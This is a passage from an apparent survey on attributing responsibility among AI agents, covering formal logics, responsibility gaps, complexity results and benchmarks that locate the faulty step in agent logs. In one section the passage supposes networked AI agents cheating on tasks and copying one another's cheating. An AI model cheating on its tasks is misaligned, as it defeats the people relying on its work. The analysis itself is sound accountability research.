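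Roles also overlap. *AutoSwarm* gives both the responsible agent and the supervisor a part in getting the result right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in practice neither may be clearly responsible, because the coordinating agent has authority over the others but little insight into their reasoning, while the agent doing the work controls the details but lacks the wider context. If the hospital gives two checkers a single joint duty, de Lima and colleagues' variable belongs to the pair, and neither checker has a duty of its own. Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan study how to split a group's obligation into individual ones that together fulfil it, with rules to keep the division fair.

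Roles can change during a task. *AutoSwarm*, for example, lets agents revise the division of labour as they work. An investigator then needs to know which roles the agents had when the wrong order arrived. Galimullin (2026) presents a logic with operators for granting actions to agents and revoking them, but these change an agent's powers, not its duties. If a checker loses its checking role but keeps its power to block, then, like the bed-booking program, it can block the order but has no duty to check it. A logic of powers alone cannot represent the loss of that duty.

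Much the same is true of access controls. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation to AI agents on the transfer of duties under a contract, but enforces it by limiting which resources an agent may use, because limiting everything an agent does is harder. A delegation may, for instance, expire at a set time or allow only a certain number of further delegations. B stayed within any such limits when it let the wrong order through. It failed to do something it should have done, and a list of permissions does not include what an agent is required to do.

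Duties may also conflict. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe a self-driving car that could avoid hitting a pedestrian by running off the road where traffic law forbids it. They leave open whether the law excuses the car. Neither of the obligation logics can represent a true conflict. Optimal options in Ramírez Abarca's logic never guarantee both φ and its opposite, and de Lima and colleagues require that there is always a way to avoid a violation. Suppose the hospital tells B to confirm every dose with a pharmacist and to decide every order within two seconds, but the pharmacist needs a minute. The modeller has to drop or weaken one of these duties before working out whether B is to blame, even though the fault may lie with the hospital for imposing both.

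Instructions to AI agents often leave duties implicit. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, say that existing delegation methods rely on simple heuristics, and call for clearly specified roles and boundaries. If the hospital told B only to "review incoming orders", it is unclear whether B had to compare each dose with the patient's weight. Someone has to decide whether it did before any of these definitions can give a result.

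Someone also has to choose the scale of value. If a wrong dose would cause mild nausea and a blocked order would mean an hour of severe pain, whether B ought to block depends on which the scale ranks as worse. The patient, the hospital and B's vendor may disagree about that ranking. Ramírez Abarca also describes a variant with separate scales for objective and subjective obligations. In that variant, B might objectively have to block an order and subjectively have to let it through, which cannot happen with a single scale.

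Defenders of these formalisms can reply that such disputes exist even when nobody writes the roles down, and that writing them down makes the disputes visible. In the team plan, B's degree is 1 if its check was a backup and 1/3 if it was a required step, and the hospital can settle which it is when it installs the agents. This is a good reply as long as the plan exists before the accident. Afterwards, the vendors of A1, A2 and B would all prefer the version that requires every task, because it gives each of their products a lower degree.

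## What if no single agent is responsible?

Suppose the hospital in the dose example has no checker. A1 and A2 order the same wrong dose at the same moment, and the patient receives it. Neither agent could have guaranteed the patient's safety, because the other might have ordered the dose anyway. If responsibility requires the power to prevent the harm whatever the others do, neither agent is responsible. This is a responsibility gap, a case where harm occurs but no single agent meets the definition of responsibility.

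In the opposite case, called diffusion, several agents meet the definition at once. With one checker, B alone is responsible, since only B could have guaranteed safety. If the hospital adds a second checker that could also have blocked the dose, both checkers are responsible, and blame can be shifted from either one to the other.

In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) finds diffusion of responsibility in a simple model of the death of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The driver can brake or leave the car to the autopilot, the autopilot can brake or hand back control, and the driver then has a last chance to brake. Neither brakes, and since each could have prevented the death, both are responsible. Only the driver made the death certain, by not braking at the end. But if the autopilot handed back control too late for anyone to brake, the handover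 made it certain.

### Agents that act in turn

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov study how hard it is to check a decision procedure for these two faults. Their model, which they call a mechanism, consists of agents that each act once in a fixed order, true-or-false variables for their actions, and a formula γ that is true if the result is acceptable. Every agent knows all the earlier moves. If A1, A2 and B act in that order, the formula is

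γ = ¬((A1 ∨ A2) ∧ ¬B)

An agent is responsible if γ turns out false and, given the earlier moves, the agent had an action that would have made γ true whatever the later agents did. For A2, the second condition is

∃A2 ∀B γ

with A1 at its actual value. It is true if A1 has not ordered the dose, because A2 can then guarantee safety by not ordering it either. It is false if A1 has ordered the dose, because B might let that order through. A mechanism is gap-free if every combination of actions that makes γ false has at least one responsible agent, and diffusion-free if every such combination has at most one.

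Acting in turn can close a responsibility gap, because later agents know what earlier ones chose. In one of the paper's examples, a salsa team must present a woman and a man in the same colour, but Ann, Bob and Charles arrive in red, white and blue. If they chose at the same time, none of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible for the failure. If Ann chose first, either man could have matched her, so both men are responsible. If she chose last, she could have matched one of them whatever they wore, so she alone is responsible.

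In the case of clemency, no order of decisions makes a single agent responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if the clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board refuses first, the governor cannot grant clemency, and the board could not have guaranteed it because the governor might have refused. A1 and A2 are in the same position when there is no checker, because A2 cannot save the patient once A1 has ordered the dose.

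With the checker, acting in turn creates diffusion. If A1 orders nothing, A2 places the only wrong order and B lets it through, A2 and B are both responsible. The hospital could remove the diffusion by hiding A1's decision from A2, because A2 would then not know that holding back was enough. Naumov suggests the same approach for three self-driving cars that collide only if they all choose the same action. In the hospital, hiding the decision would be a bad choice because it would excuse A2, which placed the only wrong order.

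Even a mechanism with exactly one responsible agent for every harm can pick the wrong one. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car and broke his neck. In the paper's model, the uncle alone is responsible, because the lorry could not have stopped in time and only he could have prevented the collision, by driving on. The model starts when the light changes. If it started a minute earlier, it could include the lorry driver's decision about how closely to follow.

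### What the theorems prove

Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether a mechanism is diffusion-free is Π₂-complete and checking whether it is gap-free is Π₃-complete. A Π₂ problem has the form "for every setting of some variables, is there a setting of the others that makes the formula true?", and a Π₃ problem adds another "for every". "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any other problem of that form. No program can solve either problem quickly in all cases unless P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

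Gaps are harder to rule out because the check has three layers: for every harmful combination of actions, some agent must have an action that prevents harm whatever later agents do. Surprisingly, checking for both gaps and shared responsibility is only Π₂-complete. This check is simpler because, if every harm must have exactly one responsible agent, the first agent able to guarantee a good result must determine with its move whether harm occurs. Otherwise, a later agent could share responsibility with it.

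The theorems apply to mechanisms written as formulas. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses trees that list every possible sequence of moves. A program can check such a tree for gaps quickly, but the tree may be exponentially larger than the formula. For three agents with two options each, anyone can do the check by hand.

Two other theorems seem to make the choice between gaps and diffusion bleaker. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* covers yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all earlier moves. Such a mechanism has no gap exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that the process always reaches a point where one agent could force either result. For example, a university dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three. No committee member can settle a majority vote alone, but the dean could have settled the matter and is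 therefore responsible for whatever the committee decides. Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that if agents take turns and see all earlier moves, every diffusion-free mechanism is also an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

Both theorems cover responsibility for good results as well as bad ones. A hospital mainly needs somebody to be responsible for harm, which is a weaker requirement. When all three agents in the dose example act at once, B is responsible for every harm without being a dictator, because B can guarantee safety but cannot force a dose on a patient when nobody has ordered one. The dean is a better model of the hospital itself. If the hospital's managers could have left the decision to a person, they are responsible for what the software decides, provided the model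 includes them.

### Wanting more than one responsible agent

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. A mechanism has peer k-oversight if, for every harm, at least k agents are responsible, meaning each had a chance to prevent it alone. They prove that if some way of distributing the decisions achieves k-oversight, then k agents are enough to achieve it. They also give an algorithm that finds such a distribution or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the number of positions the process can reach. The agents must act one at a time and see every earlier move.

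Reducing the number of agents can increase the number who are responsible. The dose example has three agents, but in most cases of harm only B is responsible. If one agent made both ordering decisions, it could guarantee safety by ordering nothing, and B could guarantee safety by blocking, so both would be responsible for every harm.

Changing who counts as an agent does not make the patient safer, since the same orders can still go out and the same checker can still miss them. If A1 and A2 are copies of one program and the same vendor controls both, the vendor already has the power that neither copy has alone. The responsibility gap between A1 and A2 then exists only in a model that leaves the vendor out.

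### Responsibility for the gap

Another remedy is to look for an agent that is responsible for the gap. Suppose there is no checker, A1 decides first, A2 sees its decision, and both order the dose. Nobody is responsible for the harm. But if A1 had not ordered the dose, A2 could have guaranteed safety and would have been responsible for any harm that followed. A1 could therefore have ensured that any harm had a responsible agent, so Jiang and Naumov call A1 second-order responsible. If nobody is second-order responsible, the search moves to third-order responsibility, and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents act once each in turn, the search always succeeds by the nth order.

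Higher-order responsibility suits organisations. If a conference assigns a paper to a reviewer who ignores it, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper, the programme chair is second-order responsible. In Shi's account, a first-order gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way, and a second-order gap often shows that the leadership did not define the managers' roles properly.

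It suits A1 and A2 less well. Only A1 is second-order responsible, because A1 went first, even though A2 saw the wrong order and placed the same one. If they order at the same moment, A1 can no longer ensure that anyone will be responsible, and the gap remains at every order of responsibility. Blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm treats A1 and A2 alike in both cases. Jiang and Naumov object that members of a blamed group can shift the blame to one another.

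### Are the gaps real?

Some gaps disappear under a different definition of responsibility. In the hospital without a checker, A1's order made certain a harm that was not inevitable beforehand. That is enough for responsibility in many stit logics, though not under Ramírez Abarca's stricter formula. Under a weaker standard, an agent is responsible if it did not take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees interpret "could have done otherwise" in roughly this way, as do Duijf and Van De Putte in *The Problem of No Hands* (2022).

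Mohsen and Naumov illustrate the difference with three agents who vote by secret ballot on whether to kill a cat, and all vote to kill it. No single vote could have saved the cat or guaranteed its death, but each agent could have done better by voting to spare it. Naumov's example of two cars at a junction is harder. The cars choose at the same time whether to slow down or keep their speed, and they collide if they make the same choice.

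| Case | Who could have prevented it alone? | Who made it certain? | Who did not do their best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 order at once, no checker | nobody | both | both |
| Three votes to kill the cat | nobody | nobody | all three |
| Two cars choose the same action | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The first two gaps come from the definition, and there seems to be little reason to keep them. The third seems real, because neither car had a better option. Any fault lies with whoever sent them to the junction without a priority rule or a radio link.

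The best-effort standard has its own difficulties. Mohsen and Naumov point out that it is meaningful only if everyone acts once and at the same time. It can also require dishonesty. Suppose a panel of three approves a drug if majorities find it safe, effective and affordable. Each member thinks the drug fails a different test, so it passes every test by two votes to one, although every member would have rejected it. A member's most effective way to stop the drug would have been to vote against it on all three tests. Under a literal reading of the standard, an honest member is to blame for not doing so.

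Duijf and Van De Putte worked out exactly when gaps arise in decisions of this kind, known as discursive dilemmas. Responsibility can also be fragmented, meaning that different agents are responsible for different aspects of the result. In Naumov's example, an assistant drops every candidate with a background in ethics from a shortlist, and an employer then picks someone with no background in AI. Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure can avoid both gaps and fragmentation only if one agent decides everything.

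*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves a related impossibility result for groups of people and AI agents. Its axioms require, among other things, that the members' shares add up to full responsibility and that every responsible member has a causal path to the outcome. Accepting a lower total weakens the impossibility but leaves some responsibility unassigned, which is itself a gap. Requiring a causal path only for the group as a whole removes the impossibility, but a member who contributed nothing may then receive a share.

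### Dividing a group's responsibility

Probabilities can produce something close to a gap. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, fish stocks collapse if more than a couple of fishermen overfish, and all of them do. Suppose there are ten, and each thinks that every other fisherman will overfish with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. One fisherman's restraint matters only if exactly two of the other nine overfish. The chance of that is

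36 × 0.9² × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.000003

so each fisherman's blameworthiness is at most three in a million. As a single agent, the ten could have saved the stocks by agreeing to hold back, and the group's blameworthiness is close to 1.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021) rule out the excuse that no single agent is responsible by assigning no probabilities to other agents' choices. They calculate a group's responsibility from its members' decisions, scoring each decision by how much it raised the chance of harm. However, they find that some reasonable lower limits on these scores conflict with some reasonable upper limits.

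*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides a group's blameworthiness among its members. Its axioms require, for example, that the shares add up to the total and that an agent's share grows if the agent contributes more to every group's blame. Only the Shapley value, which Mu and Najib also use, satisfies all the axioms. It gives ten identical fishermen 1/10 each. The table compares these average-contribution shares with the smallest coalitions that could have prevented the harm and with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

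| Case | Smallest coalitions | Degree of responsibility | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2, no checker | the pair | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Dose example | B; A1 and A2 together | B 1, A1 and A2 1/2 each | B 2/3, A1 and A2 1/6 each |
| Ten fishermen | any eight of them | 1/8 each | 1/10 each |

The coalitions are the best guide to prevention. They show that the hospital could have fixed either B or both ordering agents, and that eight fishermen had to cooperate. But they give no numbers for dividing a fine or a compensation payment. The shares can be used for that because they add up to the whole, unlike the fishermen's degrees, which add up to 1.25.

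A vendor can lower its total share, as well as its agents' degrees, by installing more copies. If it supplies both A1 and A2 in the dose example, its total share is 1/3. Adding a third copy that places the same order lowers the total to 1/4. Treating all of a vendor's copies as one agent prevents this, because the ordering program and B then have 1/2 each, however many copies the vendor installs.

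### Agents that follow an example

So far, each agent has decided independently, but AI agents may also copy one another. Suppose that, in a network of agents, seeing a neighbour cheat on a task raises an agent's chance of cheating from 0.02 to 0.44.

When agent X cheats and agent Y copies X, stit logic assigns X no responsibility for Y's cheating, because its formulas do not represent influence that falls short of certainty. Y could still have stayed honest after X cheated, so X did not make Y's cheating certain. X also could not have guaranteed Y's honesty by staying honest, since a few agents cheat without an example.

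A causal model can represent the influence with an equation such as

Y = X ∧ S

where S is true if Y is disposed to copy. If X cheats and Y copies it, X's cheating is a but-for cause of Y's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the same device for a Billy who throws only if Suzy does not. Their models do not allow equations to run in a circle, so if agents copy one another back and forth, the modeller needs a separate variable for each agent at each step.

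Adding probabilities shows how much responsibility X might have. If X could have expected Y to copy it, X's blameworthiness for Y's cheating is 0.42 before any discount for cost, because X's cheating raised the chance of Y's by that much. Y's own choice raised the chance of its cheating from 0 to 1, so Y's blameworthiness is 1.

Mu and Najib's method gives a very different result. It can treat Y's readiness to copy as a strategy of cheating with probability 0.44 after seeing X cheat and 0.02 otherwise. X's share is then 0.21 and Y's is 0.23, which add up to the 0.44 chance that Y cheats. This almost even split gives Y too little responsibility, since Y could have refused. Shares must add up to a fixed total, so whatever X receives reduces Y's share. Blameworthiness has no fixed total, so X can be blamed for setting the example without reducing Y's blame for following it.

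The same influence weakens peer oversight. Two checkers that see each other's shortcuts still count as two under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, because each could have blocked the dose alone. But if they tend to copy each other, they are more likely to fail together than checkers that never see each other's work.

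## What can be checked by machine, and what can a proof not show?

The dose example has eight combinations of choices, so a reader can check any verdict about it by hand. Thirty agents with two options each have more than a billion combinations, which only a program could go through. How well a program works depends on which of three tasks it performs.

Model checking tests whether a formula is true in a given model. An investigator who has already described an incident as a model needs only model checking to find out, for example, whether B was passively responsible for the harm.

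Satisfiability testing means deciding whether any model at all makes a formula true. It suits questions about definitions more than questions about incidents. For instance, could two agents that choose at the same moment each have the power to settle the same matter in opposite ways? In stit logic this is the formula

◇[B]¬D ∧ ◇[A1]D

which means that B could have guaranteed safety and A1 could have guaranteed harm. No model makes it true. Agents that choose at the same moment choose independently, so both could have used those options at once, and the patient would have been both safe and harmed. The result holds for every hospital, however many agents it runs, so nobody has to test it case by case.

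Synthesis means finding a strategy with a required property, such as one under which the agent never becomes responsible for harm. An agent needs synthesis to avoid responsibility rather than just learn of it afterwards.

Logicians usually ask whether a new logic is sound, complete and decidable. Its proof system is sound if every formula it proves is true in all models, and complete if it proves every formula that is true in all models. The logic is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer about whether a formula is satisfiable. Model checking on a finite model depends on none of these properties, because the program only applies the rules for truth to that model.

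### What the checks cost

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the worst-case time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. For a problem in NP, a program can verify a proposed solution quickly but may take a long time to find one. A problem in PSPACE needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time. A problem in 2EXPTIME may take doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2^n).

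Chockler and Halpern start from Eiter and Lukasiewicz's results on the 2001 definition of cause. Deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete if every variable has two values, as in the dose example, and Σ₂-complete, which is harder, if variables can have more. Solving a Σ₂ problem means deciding whether some setting of certain variables works for every setting of the others. AC2 has this form because it requires a contingency under which the outcome returns for every subset of the remaining variables.

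Finding the degree of responsibility takes only a few more steps. The program repeatedly checks whether the degree is at least some value, halving the range each time, so a model with 1,000 variables needs about ten checks. But each check may be hard. A naive program that looks for one voter's degree in a 31–0 election by trying ever larger sets of switched votes will rule out about 459 million sets before it finds that fifteen switches are enough. A person can see at once that the degree is 1/16, because the voters are interchangeable.

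Worst-case results do not account for such shortcuts, which real cases often contain. Alechina, Halpern and Logan found the problem NP-complete for team plans in general, but solvable in polynomial time for many plans of practical interest. To compute blame, a program can also work on all the situations the agent thought possible at the same time, since the result for one does not affect what it must check in another.

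For agents with strategies, De Giacomo and colleagues work out the cost separately for each part of the input.

| Form of responsibility | Outcome formula | Environment specification | Agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, or weak passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Strong passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

If the program attributes passive responsibility from a log, its running time is also polynomial in the length of the log. A hospital can therefore use long logs and elaborate checkers, but it should keep its description of what the environment may do short. The program turns that description into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, and the number of states can be doubly exponential in the size of the description. For a description of size 5, 2^(2^5) is already more than four billion. This is an upper bound,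 and many descriptions will need far fewer states.

Finding a strategy that avoids weak or strong responsibility is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so for strong responsibility, checking a proposed strategy is in the same complexity class as finding one. De Giacomo and colleagues do not give an exact complexity for the case where the investigator knows the environment's strategy, for example from reading B's code. They expect existing techniques to show that the question is decidable if the possible strategies are finite machines, and leave its complexity to future work.

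Mu and Najib prove that model checking their probabilistic logic is in PSPACE. To compute one agent's share, their algorithm goes through every coalition of the other agents and computes two minimum probabilities for each. Each calculation takes polynomial time, and the program can reuse the same memory. But with thirty agents, there are about 537 million coalitions for each agent. A program could average over a random sample of them instead, but the result would be an estimate.

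The PSPACE result also requires every formula about the future to have a deadline, as in "a crash within two steps", and strategies to be memoryless, so an agent's choice depends only on the current state. A checker that becomes stricter after two suspicious orders meets the second requirement only if the state includes the number of suspicious orders. Computing an equilibrium between reward and responsibility is also in PSPACE if the outcome is that the system reaches or avoids some state.

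Model checking has the lowest complexity in the risk logic of Gladyshev and colleagues, where the time it takes is proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Both can be very large. Each state has at most one predecessor, so the model is a tree that branches at every step. Ten rounds of the dose example, with eight combinations in each, give a tree with more than a billion endpoints. The formula can also be long because "there is an action" abbreviates an "or" with one case for each joint action of the group. A group of thirty agents with two options each needs more than a billion cases. The method is fast for a few agents over a few steps, which covers the treatment adviser and the car on the motorway.

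These theorems describe how the computation grows with the size of the problem, but they don't give run times. De Giacomo and colleagues call their investigation theoretical, though they point out that existing techniques for solving games could implement it. Mu and Najib, like Gladyshev and colleagues, present algorithms but no working tool. We can therefore only guess how large an incident a program could handle in an afternoon. The dose example would be trivial under any of these methods. Exhaustive search could not handle a network of hundreds of agents unless the modeller could group the agents or leave most of them out.

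### The price of a richer language

Ramírez Abarca combines action, knowledge, intention and two kinds of obligation in one logic. In 2023 he gave it a sound proof system, but left open whether the system was complete, whether the logic was decidable and how much computation reasoning in it would take.

These gaps matter less for a single incident, because a program can still apply the rules for truth one operator at a time on a finite model. This works for intention too, since the overlap of two of an agent's intentions always counts as an intention. In a finite model, the agent therefore has a smallest intention, and Iφ is true exactly when φ holds throughout it. If an investigator has written down what B knew and intended, a program can test whether B was motivationally responsible.

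General claims are harder to check. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether two formulas for blame agree in every possible case. If the proof system is incomplete, the formulas may agree even though the system has no proof that they do. If the logic is undecidable, no program can settle every such question.

Gladyshev and colleagues obtained a complete and decidable logic by limiting what it can express. One limit is that probabilities must come from a finite list. If the list is 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, a risk above 0.1 must be at least 0.5. This is true in every model that uses that list, so a complete system must be able to prove it, and they add an axiom to make that possible. Allowing every real number would have required axioms for real arithmetic as well.

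Formulas also have to fix the number of steps in advance. A formula can refer to one step earlier, or two, but not to "some earlier point", so an investigator who doesn't know when the checker could last have acted must write a formula for each possibility. Decidability also gives limited practical help. The proof limits how large a model the program has to consider, but that limit is doubly exponential, and trying every model up to that size would be impractical for all but the smallest formulas.

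### Witnesses and long derivations

When a program finds an agent responsible, it can often return a witness, which is evidence that people can check. For a degree of responsibility, the witness is the set of changes that makes the outcome depend on the agent. The witness for A1's degree of 1/2 is the change "A2 orders nothing", which anyone can test in the equation.

De Giacomo and colleagues' test for weak passive responsibility searches for a pair of traces. For the log with two orders and no block, where B might have been a checker that blocks lone orders, the pair is:

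- A1 and A2 order the dose, B lets it through, and the patient is harmed.
- A1 does not order the dose, A2 does, B blocks it, and the patient is safe.

The program accepts a pair only if the environment behaves identically in both members for as long as the agent does. Otherwise it could hold A1 responsible for a change in B's behaviour that A1 had no part in. Here A1's choices differ from the start, so B's may differ too. A1's vendor can read the two lines and reply that the hospital never installed such a checker. That reply challenges the assumption behind the verdict, and making it requires no knowledge of automata.

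Strong responsibility has a different kind of witness, a moment when the strategy did worse than it had to. For the robot that waters its plant twice when the goal is to water it once, the program can identify the evening of a dry day as such a moment. The plant has already been watered by then, so watering again is certain to fail, whereas stopping might still succeed.

In *Logic, Accountability and Design*, Cabalar and Pearce doubt that a logic-based system can give explanations that convince non-experts. Such a system may contain many lines of code and take so many steps that even its developers may be unable to take in all of its reasoning. They ask whether its explanations break down into simple steps that a person can follow and accept.

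Witnesses answer part of this objection. The search for a pair of traces showing that an agent is weakly responsible may be extremely long, but the pair itself can be short, and checking it doesn't require repeating the search. A finding that an agent is not weakly responsible has no such witness, because it is a claim about every alternative the agent had. The patient's family would have to trust that the program checked them all. Shares of responsibility are also hard to explain. A manufacturer can check the four probabilities for two cars at the snowy junction by hand, but with thirty cars its share would be an average over hundreds of millions of coalitions, and no single coalition would explain it.

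Cabalar and Pearce also object that most researchers working on explanation add a readable account to a logic they assume is suitable. Explaining clearly how a program applied a bad definition would not improve the result.

### From a correct proof to a correct verdict

A correct proof shows that the definition, applied to the model, gives the result the program reported, but only if the program implements the right definition. In Mu and Najib's printed algorithm for responsibility shares, the weights lack a factorial sign that their definition has. A programmer who followed the algorithm literally would give the two cars at the junction 0.24 and 0.04 instead of 0.64 and 0.24. The proof that the algorithm runs in polynomial space would not reveal this error, but another of their theorems would, because it requires the shares to add up to 0.88 and these add up to 0.28.

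The model may also be wrong about the world. Suppose a technician had disconnected B's block the week before, so that the pharmacy would have delivered the dose whatever B did. The equation D = (A1 ∨ A2) ∧ ¬B is then false of this hospital, but a program given it will still validly prove that B could have prevented the harm. The mistake would not show up in the day's log, because B never tried to block anything. To find it, the hospital would have to send a test order, have B block it and see whether the pharmacy stops.

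A specification can be wrong in a similar way, by requiring too little. Chockler and Halpern describe a method, developed with Orna Kupferman, that uses their measure to help find such faults. Suppose the specification is "the order is checked at some point", and the system checks the order at three points. The requirement would still hold if any two of the checks were removed, so each check has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. They say that many low degrees usually mean that the system has redundant parts or that the specification is incomplete. In this example, the hospital may have wanted all three checks but left that out of the specification. The program can find the pattern, but someone at the hospital has to say which explanation is right.

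Calculating a degree of responsibility correctly does not show that the definition behind it is fair, and Chockler and Halpern give a case where the law may reject theirs. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. It would be natural to charge them $50 each. But under a standard principle of American law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the injury. If Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

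Chockler and Halpern take another example from Glenn Shafer. Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300 in discomfort and lost work, so before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying caused it, which suggests damages of $100. With a hundred such neighbours, Joe would pay $3,000 in total whether he paid $30 to each of them or $100 to each of the thirty expected to fall ill, but the second method compensates only those who fall ill. Chockler and Halpern note that the law requires damage before anyone can sue, which favours the second method, but no theorem about causes establishes that requirement.

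To judge definitions, Cabalar and Pearce use the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of how a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. For Carnap, whether the replacement is correct is a question of method, not fact. On this view, people can judge 1/(k+1) only by how well it serves their purpose, and no proof could show that it is what "responsibility" really means.

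One test they list, from the computer scientist Michael Gelfond, is stability, which requires that informally equivalent descriptions remain equivalent once they are formalized. Definitions of responsibility often do badly on this test. For example, Karimian and colleagues' combined test treats B differently under the blocking and approval designs. A program can find such cases by running one definition on several versions of a model and listing the changes that alter the verdict, such as recording which order the pharmacy filled first. The hospital and the vendors would then have to argue about whether those changes should count.

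## How do symbolic formalisms compare with learned models?

Before a program can apply any definition of responsibility, someone has to describe the incident in variables and equations, or in terms of each agent's options and their results. Learned models don't need this step. A hospital could give a language model the raw log of the dose example and ask whose fault the harm was, or train a system on labelled failures to find the faulty entry. Researchers have also fitted models to recorded driving to infer how road users share the work of avoiding accidents.

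### Finding the faulty step in a log

Most recent work on logs deals with teams of language-model agents that fail at a task, and builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 logs of failed runs. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, which average about nine steps, and people designed the teams in the other 58, which average about 52. Experts labelled each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

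This definition is the but-for test with a rule for ties, and it has the same weakness. In the dose example, correcting only A1's order or only A2's order changes nothing, so the decisive step is B's failure to block. If A2 had placed the only wrong order, correcting either A2's step or B's would have saved the patient, and A2's step would be labeled decisive because it came first. A1's extra mistake therefore moves the label from A2 to B. If there is no checker and both agents order the dose, no step meets the definition, but the format still requires an answer.

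Language models did badly at this task at first. *AgenTracer* reported that the leading reasoning models of 2025 were generally less than 10% accurate. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models by asking them directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52% of the short logs. On the long logs, Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. Opus 4.8 did slightly better on steps, at 39%, but the percentages imply a test set of 28 long logs, so the two models differ by one log.

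Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 13%. They conclude that models' internal activity contains more information about the failure than their answers do. That may be true, but the classifier learned from labelled examples and the model answered without them, so some of the gap may come from that training.

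Other methods organise the log before a language model judges it. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, keeping the steps that handed work over or share a number or other detail with a later step. The language model then reads those steps in detail, with an outline of the rest. Compared with ten earlier methods rerun under the same conditions, CoLFA found the responsible step most often and at the lowest cost. It was right in 47% of the Who&When logs but in only 24% of those in LongRCA, a benchmark whose logs average 156 steps. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because the model saw the task's correct answer on Who&When but not on LongRCA.

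Deng and colleagues have a language model draw a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, mark the suspicious steps, and trace where each error began and spread. In one log, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is in the table. Step 19 then gives the answer as five films instead of six. The graph links the three steps, and the model correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. The method identifies the right agent in 72% of the Who&When logs and the right step in 53%.

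The graph resembles a causal model without equations. It shows that step 19 depended on step 16, but it has no rule for determining what step 19 would have been if step 16 had been right, so the language model has to infer that.

### Systems trained on labelled failures

Training a system to find errors takes many labelled failures, and experts label slowly. *Who&When Pro* therefore creates failures by replaying a successful run up to some step, inserting an error there and letting the run continue. It keeps only the runs that the error caused to fail, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures whose labels are based on actual interventions. The design also excludes cases like the dose example, because a run with one inserted error never contains two errors that were each enough to cause the failure.

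*AgenTracer* uses similar methods to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, which beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18%. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn each step into numbers, and a smaller network then scores how anomalous the step is. The simplest system, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses no language model. It represents each log entry by its words and word fragments, giving rare ones more weight. It learns from training logs which words and fragments distinguish the faulty entry from the others, then picks the entry with the highest total score in a new log.

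| System | Logs | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 of the Pro logs | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | all 6,257 Pro text logs | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural failures | 27.1% |

The natural failures in the last row come from TraceElephant, the benchmark of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Duan and colleagues' program was trained on far fewer logs there, about 175 at a time compared with 5,000, which must explain some of the fall. But inserted errors also seem to be easier to spot. When Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words, the program still found 87% of the inserted errors, so it can find them with little information about what the agents were doing. On agent frameworks that were not in its training data, it was right in 49.0% of the logs, slightly below the 49.4% it would have reached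 by always choosing the last step.

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent Pro logs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". A hospital shouldn't take high scores on those logs as evidence that a system could find the responsible agent in a real accident. The 27% figure is a better guide, though it is still about three times what random guessing achieves.

### Disagreement over the labels

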